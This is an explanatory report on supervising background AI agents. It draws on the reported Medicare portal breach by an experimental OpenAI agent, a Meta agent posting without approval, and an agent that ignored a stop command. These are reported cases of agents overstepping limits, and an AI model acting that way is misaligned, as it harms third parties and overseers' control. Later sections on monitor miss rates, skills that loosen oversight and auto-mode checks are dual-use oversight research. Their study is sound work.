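In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal run by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government learned of it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's own statement.

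The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. Its task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the server of the Medicare statistics portal run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. According to IT-Online, it ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

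The OpenAI agent tried to breach Medicare between about four and five in the morning in Australia, when no user was waiting for its answer. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent had met blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer". Someone following the run would probably have found it odd that a question about skin medicines had led the agent to Medicare, but the news took months to reach others.

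| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |
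| September 24 | The government announces it | 97 |

The detection delay depends on which organisation is counted. It was up to 54 days for OpenAI, which could have stopped the agent or changed its training, and 84 for Services Australia, which could repair the portal. The lack of anyone watching the agent explains at most the first figure, because for the next 29 days OpenAI knew about the breach but had not told the agency. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the form of the notice to a parliamentary committee by saying that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Kwon accepted that going directly to government officials would have been more appropriate.

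The email went to an address meant for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours before a daily check found it. Information Age reports that the agency confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and that the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email. The agency's systems had not raised the alarm in June either, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

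OpenAI had the records it needed from the start. It found the breach only when another incident, involving the software platform Hugging Face, led it to look back through what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At one second per run, one person would need about 32 years to look at a billion. Traces shorten the delay in finding a breach only if someone reads them, and at this scale people cannot read most of them, so they need some way of deciding which ones matter.

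It was also difficult to reconstruct events afterwards. On September 10, OpenAI told the agency by email that its review had found no evidence that credentials had been accessed. It later said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. Services Australia therefore began its work with an incomplete account from OpenAI, the only organization that had records from the agent's side.

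In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI apologized and accepted that it should have responded better. It says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and urgently alerted staff. Kwon told the committee that such incidents are now reported immediately.

The case is limited evidence about background agents in general. It involved a training run of an experimental model, so a customer's scheduled agent may face tighter restrictions, and its owner may have fewer runs to check. The harm was also modest. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describing the impact as "relatively minor". On the other hand, the breach became known because OpenAI went looking for it. Breaches that nobody looks for have no measured detection delay, so known cases could easily make detection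 seem faster than it is.

### The Meta forum post: two hours

The other well-documented delay is much shorter. In March 2026 a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyze a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information, which saw an internal incident report, writes that the agent posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval. A second employee followed the advice. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, this set off a chain of events that gave unauthorized employees access to sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data.

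This was a surface agent by its trigger, since the engineer had asked it for the analysis. But the engineer had no say in the post, so the agent was working in the background for that one action. The exposure happened only when an employee acted on the post, and that employee may have assumed that the engineer stood behind the advice. Limiting the agent's access to data would not have prevented this, because the employee made the change using their own access.

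The exposure at Meta lasted two hours, so someone must have noticed it in less time than that. The contrast with the 12 weeks in the Medicare case probably has a lot to do with where the effects appeared. At Meta they appeared in the company's own systems, where the people who noticed could also fix the problem. In the Medicare case they appeared on another organization's server while OpenAI had the trace, and neither organization knew that the other had something to look for. Two incidents are far too few to estimate a typical delay, but they suggest that distance from the people affected matters as much as the agent's hours of work.

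### How many agents can one person supervise?

An agent that needs no company leaves its user free to start another. Robotics researchers faced the same question two decades ago, and they call the number of robots that one person can keep supplied with attention the fan-out. Their model uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot goes on working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to that state. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use these to find the largest team that one person can manage:

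fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

While one robot works alone, the person has time to attend to others. The number of others is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, and the extra 1 is the robot they started with. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) derives the same result from the share of a person's time that each robot takes up. If an agent can work for 40 minutes and then needs a five-minute review, it takes up five minutes in every 45, or one ninth of the person's time, so the fan-out is nine. If each review takes 20 minutes, the fan-out is three.

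The shorter review lets one person oversee more agents but leaves less time to check each action. At two actions a minute, each agent takes 80 actions between reviews. A five-minute review allows less than four seconds per action, and a 20-minute review allows 15 seconds. If the agents pause during reviews, nine agents with five-minute reviews take 7,680 actions in an eight-hour day, of which nearly eight would be harmful at the earlier error rate. Three agents with 20-minute reviews take 1,920, of which about two would be harmful. The person with nine agents gets four times as much work done, but also has four times as many harmful actions to find and a quarter of the time to find each one.

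### Waiting time and the drone experiments

The basic formula assumes that the person moves from one agent to the next without delay and that each agent needs attention exactly when its turn comes. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) dropped these assumptions for uncrewed aircraft by adding waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. A vehicle may wait because the operator is working out what it was doing, is dealing with another vehicle, or has not noticed that it needs attention. If these waits add up to five minutes per review, the fan-out in the example falls from nine to five (40 ÷ 10 + 1).

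In their simulation of identical, independent aircraft, including wait times in the calculation cut the predicted number that one operator could control by up to 67%. Most of this loss came from operators failing to notice that an aircraft needed them. Even a highly automated system, which needed the operator only in exceptional cases, had 36% less capacity than the formula without wait times predicted. Fewer requests should shorten queues, but they don't help an operator who has lost track of what is going on.

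A little variation is enough to create queues. Suppose the nine agents still average 40 minutes of work and five minutes of review, but both times vary at random, as in a standard queueing model. On average, each agent then waits more than nine minutes for its review, and between six and seven of the nine are working at any moment. The supervisor is still idle for about 17% of the day because the requests come in bunches.

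Experiments also suggest that people's performance suffers well before all their time is taken up. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to new targets. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance declines seriously once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time. Under the fan-out formula, the operator is busy 100% of the time. With a 70% limit, the supervisor in the example could manage six agents instead of nine.

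These results apply only partly to software agents. An aircraft keeps flying while it waits for instructions and may run out of fuel, whereas a coding agent that stops to ask a question loses only time. But reviewing code or a chain of transactions may take more thought than redirecting a missile, and a person who switches between unrelated projects has to recall what each agent was supposed to do.

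Developers nevertheless run many agents at once. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that he ran five sessions in his terminal and another five to ten on the web. By the formula, someone who spends five minutes on each review could keep 10 to 15 agents busy only if each worked well alone for 45 to 70 minutes. If each agent stops after 45 seconds and the user takes 45 seconds to answer, the user can keep only two busy.

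Cherny's habits are those of an expert on his own product. Wu and colleagues' survey covered a wider range of developers but did not vary the number of agents, so it doesn't show at what point supervision stops working. A direct test would give the same developers two, five or ten agents, plant errors in the agents' work and count how many the developers catch.

### Where the fan-out model fails

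Neglect time is hard to define for software because it depends on what the supervisor will tolerate. The 40 minutes in the example could be how long the agent usually works before it stops and asks for help. But if a supervisor wants no error to go unseen for more than ten minutes, the neglect time is at most ten minutes, however well the agent works, and five-minute reviews limit the fan-out to three. Product comparisons that count how many agents a person can keep busy probably use the first meaning, but the second matters more for oversight.

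The model also fits gradual decline better than sudden harm. A robot that drifts off its route becomes less useful by the minute, so there is a sensible time to go back to it. A coding agent can work perfectly for 39 minutes and then delete a database. Its average performance would justify a long neglect time despite the risk of such a loss.

Longer runs don't necessarily raise the fan-out, because they leave more to review. If 40 minutes of work takes five minutes to check, eight hours of work should take an hour to check with the same care. The ratio of working time to checking time is still eight to one, so the fan-out is still nine. It rises only if the agent makes checking easier or the person checks less of the work, and a count of agents per person doesn't distinguish between the two.

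Above all, the formula assumes that the agents are independent. Crandall and colleagues state this condition for their predictions, and it may hold for nine agents working on unrelated projects. If all nine edit the same program, the supervisor also has to check whether their changes fit together, and there are 36 pairs to compare. Suppose comparing each pair takes one minute in every 45-minute round. Six agents then fill the round, with 30 minutes of reviews and 15 of comparisons, so the fan-out falls from nine to six even though each agent is as capable as before.

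Shared work also shortens the time an agent can safely go unchecked. Just after the supervisor reviews its work, one agent may introduce a bug into a function that another agent starts using a minute later. A supervisor who checks the agents in order could approve the second agent's work before returning to the first, and by then several others may depend on the faulty function.

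## What can take the place of a person watching?

When nobody watches a run, its owner can limit beforehand what the agent can do, have software check its actions as it works, and examine or undo them afterwards. Each measure leaves some risks uncovered, so a background agent usually needs several.

| When | Measure | Deals with | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Narrow permissions | Every action outside the permitted kinds | Harmful uses of permitted actions |
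| Before | Spending limit | Large or runaway costs | Small wrong purchases; harm that costs nothing |
| Before | Agreed plan | A misunderstood task | Harmful steps within a good plan |
| During | Automated check | Actions that clearly exceed the request | Ambiguous requests; actions exempt from the check |
| During | Alert | Cases that need a person's judgment | Harm that sets off no alert; alerts nobody reads in time |
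| During | Pause for approval | Consequential actions chosen in advance | Harm done in small steps before the pause |
| During | Stop | Further harm in a run that has gone wrong | Harm already done; runs nobody knows about |
| After | Trace | Working out what happened | Anything outside the record |
| After | Review by sample | Common errors | Rare errors |
| After | Rollback | Reversible changes | Leaked data, physical harm |

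### Before the run

Permissions prevent whole kinds of action. Staufer and colleagues record that Claude Code could write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. Users could also turn on a sandbox, a closed-off environment that separates the agent's commands from other files and the network. An agent confined like this cannot delete files on a colleague's server, however badly it misunderstands the task, but it can still ruin everything in its own folder. Anthropic notes that each new capability in a sandbox needs configuring, and that any task requiring network access breaks the isolation.

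The effectiveness of a spending limit depends on whether it applies to each purchase or to the whole run. An agent limited to $50 per purchase can still spend $5,000 in a night by making 100 purchases, whereas a $200 limit on the whole run would stop it after four such purchases. A limit on the number of actions ends a run that is stuck in a loop. Neither limit helps with harm that takes few actions and little money, such as emailing a customer's medical history to the wrong person.

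An agreed plan guards against misunderstandings. For an unattended run, it can also settle what the agent should do about an ambiguous instruction, such as skipping that step and leaving a question for the morning. But approving a plan doesn't hold the agent to it unless something checks the agent's actions against the plan.

### Skills that tell agents not to ask

Owners often set limits by writing instructions, such as "ask before changing the shared server". These make a violation less likely, but they can't stop an agent that ignores or misreads them, and other instructions may contradict them. Many agents now load skills, which are reusable packages of instructions that people share and copy, so one line in a popular skill can change how thousands of agents behave.

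Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, searched 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from public GitHub repositories for instructions that loosen oversight by letting an agent act with less human involvement. They found sentences and code lines that matched 36 patterns of wording about oversight, labelled 2,097 of them with help from an AI model, and trained a classifier to label all 1.37 million matches.

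Some 88,000 skills (5.8%) contained a directive that loosened oversight, while 16.9% contained at least one that tightened it. In the hand-labelled sample, 33.9% of the loosening directives used permission flags, such as a setting that makes a program skip its own prompts. Another 27.4% were instructions not to ask for confirmation, and 16.0% were instructions not to stop. Most of the loosening directives (70.1%) applied unconditionally rather than only in, for instance, a test environment.

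Sanko and Tian regard most of these directives as conveniences, not attacks. A developer tired of confirming every installation writes a skill that answers yes automatically. That may be sensible on a disposable machine, but less so when someone else's agent loads the skill overnight on a computer with real data. About 12,500 skills combined a loosening directive with commands that delete data, take administrator rights or run downloaded code directly.

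Existing security scanners don't help much, because they look for malicious content. On a test set of 400 items, the better of two open-source scanners, with its AI analysis turned on, caught 46% of the directives that loosen oversight, and 27% of its flags were correct. Nearly a quarter of its flags were on directives that tighten oversight. When Sanko and Tian asked the same AI model about oversight instead of malice, it caught 61%, and 71% of its flags were correct.

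Sanko and Tian estimate, with wide uncertainty, that their search found only about a third of the loosening directives, so the true number is probably higher. They measured what skills contain and did not test whether agents follow these directives. Even so, their results are a good reason to enforce important limits in software outside the agent. If a skill contains an instruction to proceed without asking, a sandbox will still restrict the agent, but a limit that exists only as an instruction may fail.

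### Why rules on single actions are too weak

Even limits enforced by software usually apply to one action at a time. Suppose a company's support agent is allowed to read customer records so it can answer questions about orders, and to email people outside the company so it can write to suppliers. Each action is harmless by itself, but reading a record and then emailing an outsider could leak the record. A permission list that allows both actions also allows this sequence, but forbidding either would prevent the agent from doing its job.

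Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that apply to the agent's path, the sequence of steps it has taken so far. They define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, including its registered purpose and owner, P is its path so far, and s is its proposed next action. Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organization's agents, such as which kinds of data each has read. The result is the probability that s would violate the policy. Software calculates it before the action happens, so the organization can still prevent the violation.

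For the support agent, a simple policy would return 0 for an email to an outsider at the start of a run and 1 for the same email after the agent has read a customer record. Kaptein and colleagues also describe a graded version, which divides the highest sensitivity rating of any data read so far by the maximum rating. If the most sensitive data read so far is a customer record rated 4 out of 5, an email to an outsider scores 0.8. The software can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether a person has given approval, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path at every step.

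In these terms, an ordinary permission list is a policy that depends only on the agent and the type of action, not on the path. An instruction in a prompt changes what the agent is likely to propose but doesn't evaluate any proposal, so it isn't a policy.

When several policies apply, their results combine into the probability that the action violates at least one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

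Depending on this score, the software allows the action, pauses the run (for example to ask a person), or blocks the action and ends the task. The formula treats the violations as independent, so small scores accumulate. If 20 policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64. The software may then block an action that no single policy would have blocked.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, whose product is the paper's worked example. The product's scores indicate severity because the data needed to turn them into real probabilities doesn't exist yet. The method also depends on accurate labels. If nobody has marked a spreadsheet as containing customer details, reading it won't affect the score of an email the agent sends later. Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents don't plan around the checks,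 an assumption they call fragile.

A crude path policy would also block legitimate work. After reading a customer's record, the support agent could not reply even to that customer. A better policy would compare the recipient with the record, which the formula permits because s includes the content of the proposed action. Somebody would still have to anticipate each exception of this kind.

### Automated checks and the problem of shared faults

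Claude Code's auto mode uses an AI model to judge whether an action goes beyond what the user asked for, so users don't have to write every exception in advance. In the design Anthropic first described, a fast filter gives a yes or no answer and errs toward blocking, and it flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions. This reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

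When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program asks the user what to do, or ends the run if there is no user.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, someone who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

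An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, focused on cases like this, where the user's aim was clear but the limits of the task were not. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the check missed 115 of 142 overreaching actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Some of the misses were file edits inside the project, which skip the check, but the check's AI model still missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions it reviewed. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and the test used an older model, so 81% is a poor estimate of the usual miss rate. The results do suggest that vague instructions are especially risky for an unattended run.

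The security company Backslash Security questions whether one AI model can guard another. Two models that learned from similar data may misread a request in the same way, so the check would approve the mistake it is meant to stop. Anthropic's design partly addresses this by giving the check the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the web pages it reads. A persuasive excuse or a hostile web page therefore cannot influence the check directly.

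The test results are also evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that the check shares every fault of the agent. Claude had attempted all the real overreaching actions in Anthropic's test set, and a check built on another Claude model still blocked most of them. The misses on ambiguous tasks are more worrying, because hiding the agent's explanation from the check doesn't help if the check interprets the request as the agent did.

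Fixed rules avoid this problem, since they don't interpret anything. Anthropic has moved some way toward them with "hard denies", which are actions the check should never approve, such as sending secrets outside. The check's AI model still has to recognize these actions, though. For high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

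### How many alerts can people handle?

An automated check can also refer doubtful cases to a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "oversight layer" for a monitoring system that detects when an agent needs outside intervention, combined with an interface for intervening. The intervention might come from the user, a manager who reviews agents that employees use, or another automated system.

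An oversight layer can reject an unsafe action or help a stuck agent continue without restarting its work. It can also record who approved what, which makes it easier to establish responsibility later. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore the layer's alerts if they are too frequent or hard to understand.

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alerts when harm is rare. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. A check catches 89% of the harmful ones, auto mode's rate in the experiment with planted commands, and wrongly flags an assumed 1% of the harmless ones.

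- Harmful actions flagged: 10 × 0.89 = 8.9
- Harmless actions flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

The company therefore gets about 109 alerts a day, of which about 9 are real, even though the check judges about 99% of all actions correctly. It also misses one harmful action a day. Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each takes nine hours, more than one person's working day.

Nearly all of the workload comes from false alarms, so catching more of the harmful actions would barely change it. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, there would be about 49 alerts a day. The rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alerts to be real.

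Computer security teams have faced this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses models of a reviewer who tires to argue that sending more cases to a person can reduce safety. As a hypothetical example, a reviewer might recognize 90% of the harmful actions among 50 alerts a day but only 40% among 500. If a selective check includes 8 of the 10 harmful actions in its 50 alerts, the reviewer finds about seven. If a broader check includes all 10 in its 500, the reviewer finds four. The paper did not study real reviewers, but the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with its argument.

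*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the organization should slow the work, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people handle irreversible or unfamiliar ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that each alert name what is at stake, list the options with a recommendation, and ask a question the reviewer can answer in one line.

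### Pauses that adapt to the user

For some actions, such as large payments, the owner may want the agent to wait for approval however harmless the action looks. Circumstances may change while it waits, so the agent should check again once the action is approved. For example, a colleague may have opened a file that nobody was using when the agent asked to delete it. The request should also mention relevant earlier steps, since a reviewer who sees only a polite email to a supplier won't know that the agent has just read customer records.

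It is hard to decide in advance which actions should make an agent pause. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts when it pauses based on the user's responses. It first applies hard constraints, such as a ban on writing to a particular folder. For other actions, a small statistical model calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change and how often the user has approved or refused similar actions.

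In the paper's demonstration, actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also go ahead but appear in a summary afterwards, and those below 0.20 wait for the user. Each user decision updates the model, and the user can withdraw trust in one area without resetting the rest.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two programming tasks with simulated users. For a cautious user, Hedwig paused six times in 11 operations, including all four times an AI judge considered a pause necessary. Claude Code, working from written instructions, paused at only two of those four. For a permissive user, Hedwig paused four times when no pause was necessary. The test was run only once, and Hedwig started with 60 training examples while Claude Code started with none.

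Learning from approvals is risky if the approvals are careless. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and an agent that assumed each approval was careful would soon stop asking. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help. But it doesn't yet account for whether a change can be undone, and when the user is asleep, that matters more than whether they have approved something similar before.

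### Stopping an agent, and requiring that people can

A stop control should work without the agent's cooperation. When Summer Yue told OpenClaw to stop deleting her email, she was relying on the agent to obey, and it didn't. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends giving reviewers the authority to revoke an agent's tool access or force a switch to manual work. An unattended run also needs an automatic stop, such as auto mode's limit on repeated blocks.

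The owner also has to decide what happens when the checking software fails. Kaptein and colleagues argue that agents should then stop working wherever regulation requires the checks, though one fault can then halt all of a company's agents.

Governments could require companies to provide such controls. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, compare this to laws that make marketers include a one-click unsubscribe button in their emails. They examined 22 agent systems and identified six features that regulators could require:

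- visible reasoning, plans and actions
- ways to interrupt the agent or take over from it
- a "watch mode" that requires the user's supervision during sensitive work
- rules that users can set themselves
- memory that users can inspect and edit
- a sandbox whose condition users can see

Rules about an agent's interface also affect the system behind it, since a company cannot offer a working stop button without building a way to stop the agent. Feng and colleagues would start by requiring features that companies have little commercial reason to provide, such as information about whether a sandbox has started to leak. They also want safety institutes and outside evaluators to test whether the required features work.

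Visible plans and watch mode do little for a user who is asleep, but rules, stop controls and editable memory would help with background agents too. For example, if editable memory had been required, OpenAI would have had to give users from the start a way to edit what Dots remembered.

### After the run

OpenAI uses an AI model to read the traces of its internal coding agents. The model reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends, according to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months the model reviewed tens of millions of runs. It raised no alerts of the highest severity and about 1,000 of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate.

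The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but problems that both missed would not show up in this comparison. The Medicare breach may have fallen outside the monitor's scope, since it happened while OpenAI was training and evaluating a model. OpenAI plans to eventually block actions before they happen.

To find out what a monitor misses, people have to look at cases it didn't flag. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends reviewing a sample of these to estimate the miss rate, and reviewing flagged cases to estimate false alarms. But sampling is a poor way to catch any particular error. In the earlier example, about 9,891 actions a day raise no alert, and about one of them is harmful. Someone who checked 100 of these a day at random would find a harmful one about every 90 days. It makes more sense to sample heavily from risky work, such as runs that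 involved customer data, and adjust for this when estimating the overall rate.

Traces create a risk of their own because they contain copies of the sensitive data that agents handle. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping the contents of each step separate from the record of which rules applied and what the software decided. Auditors could read that record freely, but only people investigating an incident should see the contents.

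Rollback can repair some of the damage that a trace reveals. It can also be part of an automated check. In the test setup of *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the system rolls back any command the check blocks and tells the agent why. Rolling back after a long delay is harder, because restoring a file may break everything the agent has built on it since.

Chan and colleagues point out that nobody can undo physical harm or the leak of a secret that somebody has already read. They also describe a moral hazard, in which developers and users take less care to prevent mistakes because they expect someone else to reverse them. As a possible remedy, they suggest making rollback a kind of insurance, with a premium or a deductible, so that careless users bear some of the cost.

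### What monitoring costs

Logging everything agents do is expensive. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. Storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractical, and other companies hold some of the data. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less detail and concentrating on high-risk work. An agent that summarizes meetings needs less monitoring than one that checks loan applications.

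They also cite logging one in every 1,000 packets of network traffic. This works for networks because an attack often involves many packets, but an agent can do serious harm with one action. If 10 out of 10,000 actions were harmful, such a log would keep 10 actions, with only about a 1% chance of including a harmful one.

Real-time checks now need much less computing. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which look for policy violations in a model's output, originally added 23% to the computing needed. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the company reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive analysis only on whatever looked risky. Auto mode's two stages work the same way. If the fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions, only about 850 of every 10,000 harmless actions need the slower analysis.

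A cheaper model can sometimes do the job as well as a more expensive one. Sanko and Tian's combination of two small models matched GPT-5.4 at finding loosening directives, for six cents per 1,000 items instead of 70 cents to $1.10. Checking an agent's actions would cost more because the model has to read more of the history. Even so, paying a person to spend nine hours a day on 109 alerts could easily cost more than the computing.

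Srikumar and Nguyen consider the objection that companies should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. They answer that restrictions depend on people predicting failures, whereas monitoring is for the failures they can't predict. But an owner writing a list of permitted websites has to predict only what the agent will need. Even so, such a list might not have stopped the agent that was researching medicine costs. It broke in through the public reporting page of the Medicare statistics portal, which the owner might well have put on the list.

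## Does dividing work among agents add errors or catch them?

An automated check can be an agent, and many owners divide a whole job among several agents. When the agents share a goal and an owner, dividing the work can catch errors, because one agent can check what another has done. It can also add errors, because information can get lost at every handover. In experiments, teams do best on work that splits into separate parts, and do worse than a single agent when each step depends on the one before. Agents are also poor at spotting each other's subtler mistakes, so catching them depends largely on evidence from outside the team, such as a test or a person trying out the result.

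### How agents work together

Independent agents each do the task, or part of it, without seeing one another's results. A program then joins the parts, or compares the answers and takes a majority vote. A person or an automated check fits best just before that step. If all the agents answered the same question, disagreement between them is a useful warning. If each did a different part, there is nothing to compare, so every part needs its own check.

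An orchestrator divides the task, gives each subagent its part, reads the results, and either asks for more work or assembles the final version. A person can check the plan before any subagent starts, each result as it comes back, or the finished work, and the orchestrator can check the results too. But a mistake in dividing the task affects every subagent, and perhaps none of them will see enough of the whole task to notice it.

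Agents that discuss as equals each propose an answer, read the others' answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, they vote or settle on a consensus. No single agent is responsible for the result, so a check has to come between rounds or at the end. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticized one another's views until a correct minority view disappeared. Someone who reads only the consensus may never learn that one agent had been right. Keeping each agent's first answer would let a reviewer see the minority view.

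Agents can also work in sequence, each building on the last one's output. In another case from the same paper, later agents never checked whether the evidence they received had any substance, and the sequence ended in a confident estimate. Work done in sequence therefore needs checks at the handovers. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) also suggests checking each agent's task and role and the criteria for calling the work finished. These checks apply to any of these forms.

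### How errors add up

Suppose a task has n parts, and an agent makes an error in each part with probability p. A check catches an error with probability d, after which someone fixes it. Any uncaught error spoils the whole. A part then contains an uncaught error with probability p(1 − d). If the parts are independent, the probability that the whole task fails is:

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

A task with five parts, each with a 5% error rate, fails 22.6% of the time with no check (1 − 0.95^5) and 4.9% of the time with a check that catches 80% of errors (1 − 0.99^5).

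A single agent that did all five parts with the same error rate would also fail 22.6% of the time, so dividing the work does not by itself change the failure rate. Handovers can add errors. If each of four handovers has a 2% chance of losing something essential, the failure rate without checks rises to 28.6%. Dividing the work reduces errors if it adds a check that the single agent would not have had.

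The formula assumes that errors in different parts are independent. But agents built on the same model may all misread an instruction in the same way. In the extreme case, either all five parts are wrong or none is, and the unchecked task fails only 5% of the time. Shared errors therefore make the unchecked task fail less often, but every part is wrong when it does.

Voting among agents catches fewer errors when the agents tend to make the same mistakes. If three agents answer the same question and each is wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time when their errors are independent. If they always make the same mistake together, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single agent.

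The value of d also depends on whose errors the check is looking for. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives the probability that an error gets past a checker that tends to miss the same things as the maker:

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here q is the checker's general chance of missing an error, and ρ is the correlation between the maker erring and the checker missing it. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.2, an error gets past the checker in 1% of parts if the correlation is zero, as before. If the correlation is 0.2, the checker misses 55% of the maker's errors instead of 20%. An error then gets through in 2.7% of parts, and the five-part task fails 13% of the time. At a correlation of about 0.46, the highest possible with these numbers, the checker catches no errors.

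There is good evidence that AI models share mistakes, even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an overlap of 87% on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

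### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Teams of agents often do better than single agents simply because they use more computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by giving single agents and teams the same prompts and tools and matching their total reasoning budgets, at an average of 4,800 tokens (small pieces of text) per trial. They tested four types of team: independent agents, an orchestrator with subagents, agents working as equals, and a hybrid in which an orchestrator's subagents could also talk to one another.

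The latest version of the study has 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a form of organization. It uses six benchmarks and nine models, which come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarizes for Google an earlier version with 180 configurations. The table shows each team's success rate relative to the single agent's on five of the benchmarks.

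| Task | Single agent's success | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth benchmark, which used command-line tasks, single agents succeeded 34.4% of the time. Independent agents did 1.7% better and orchestrated teams 19.2% worse. Across all the benchmarks and forms, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%).

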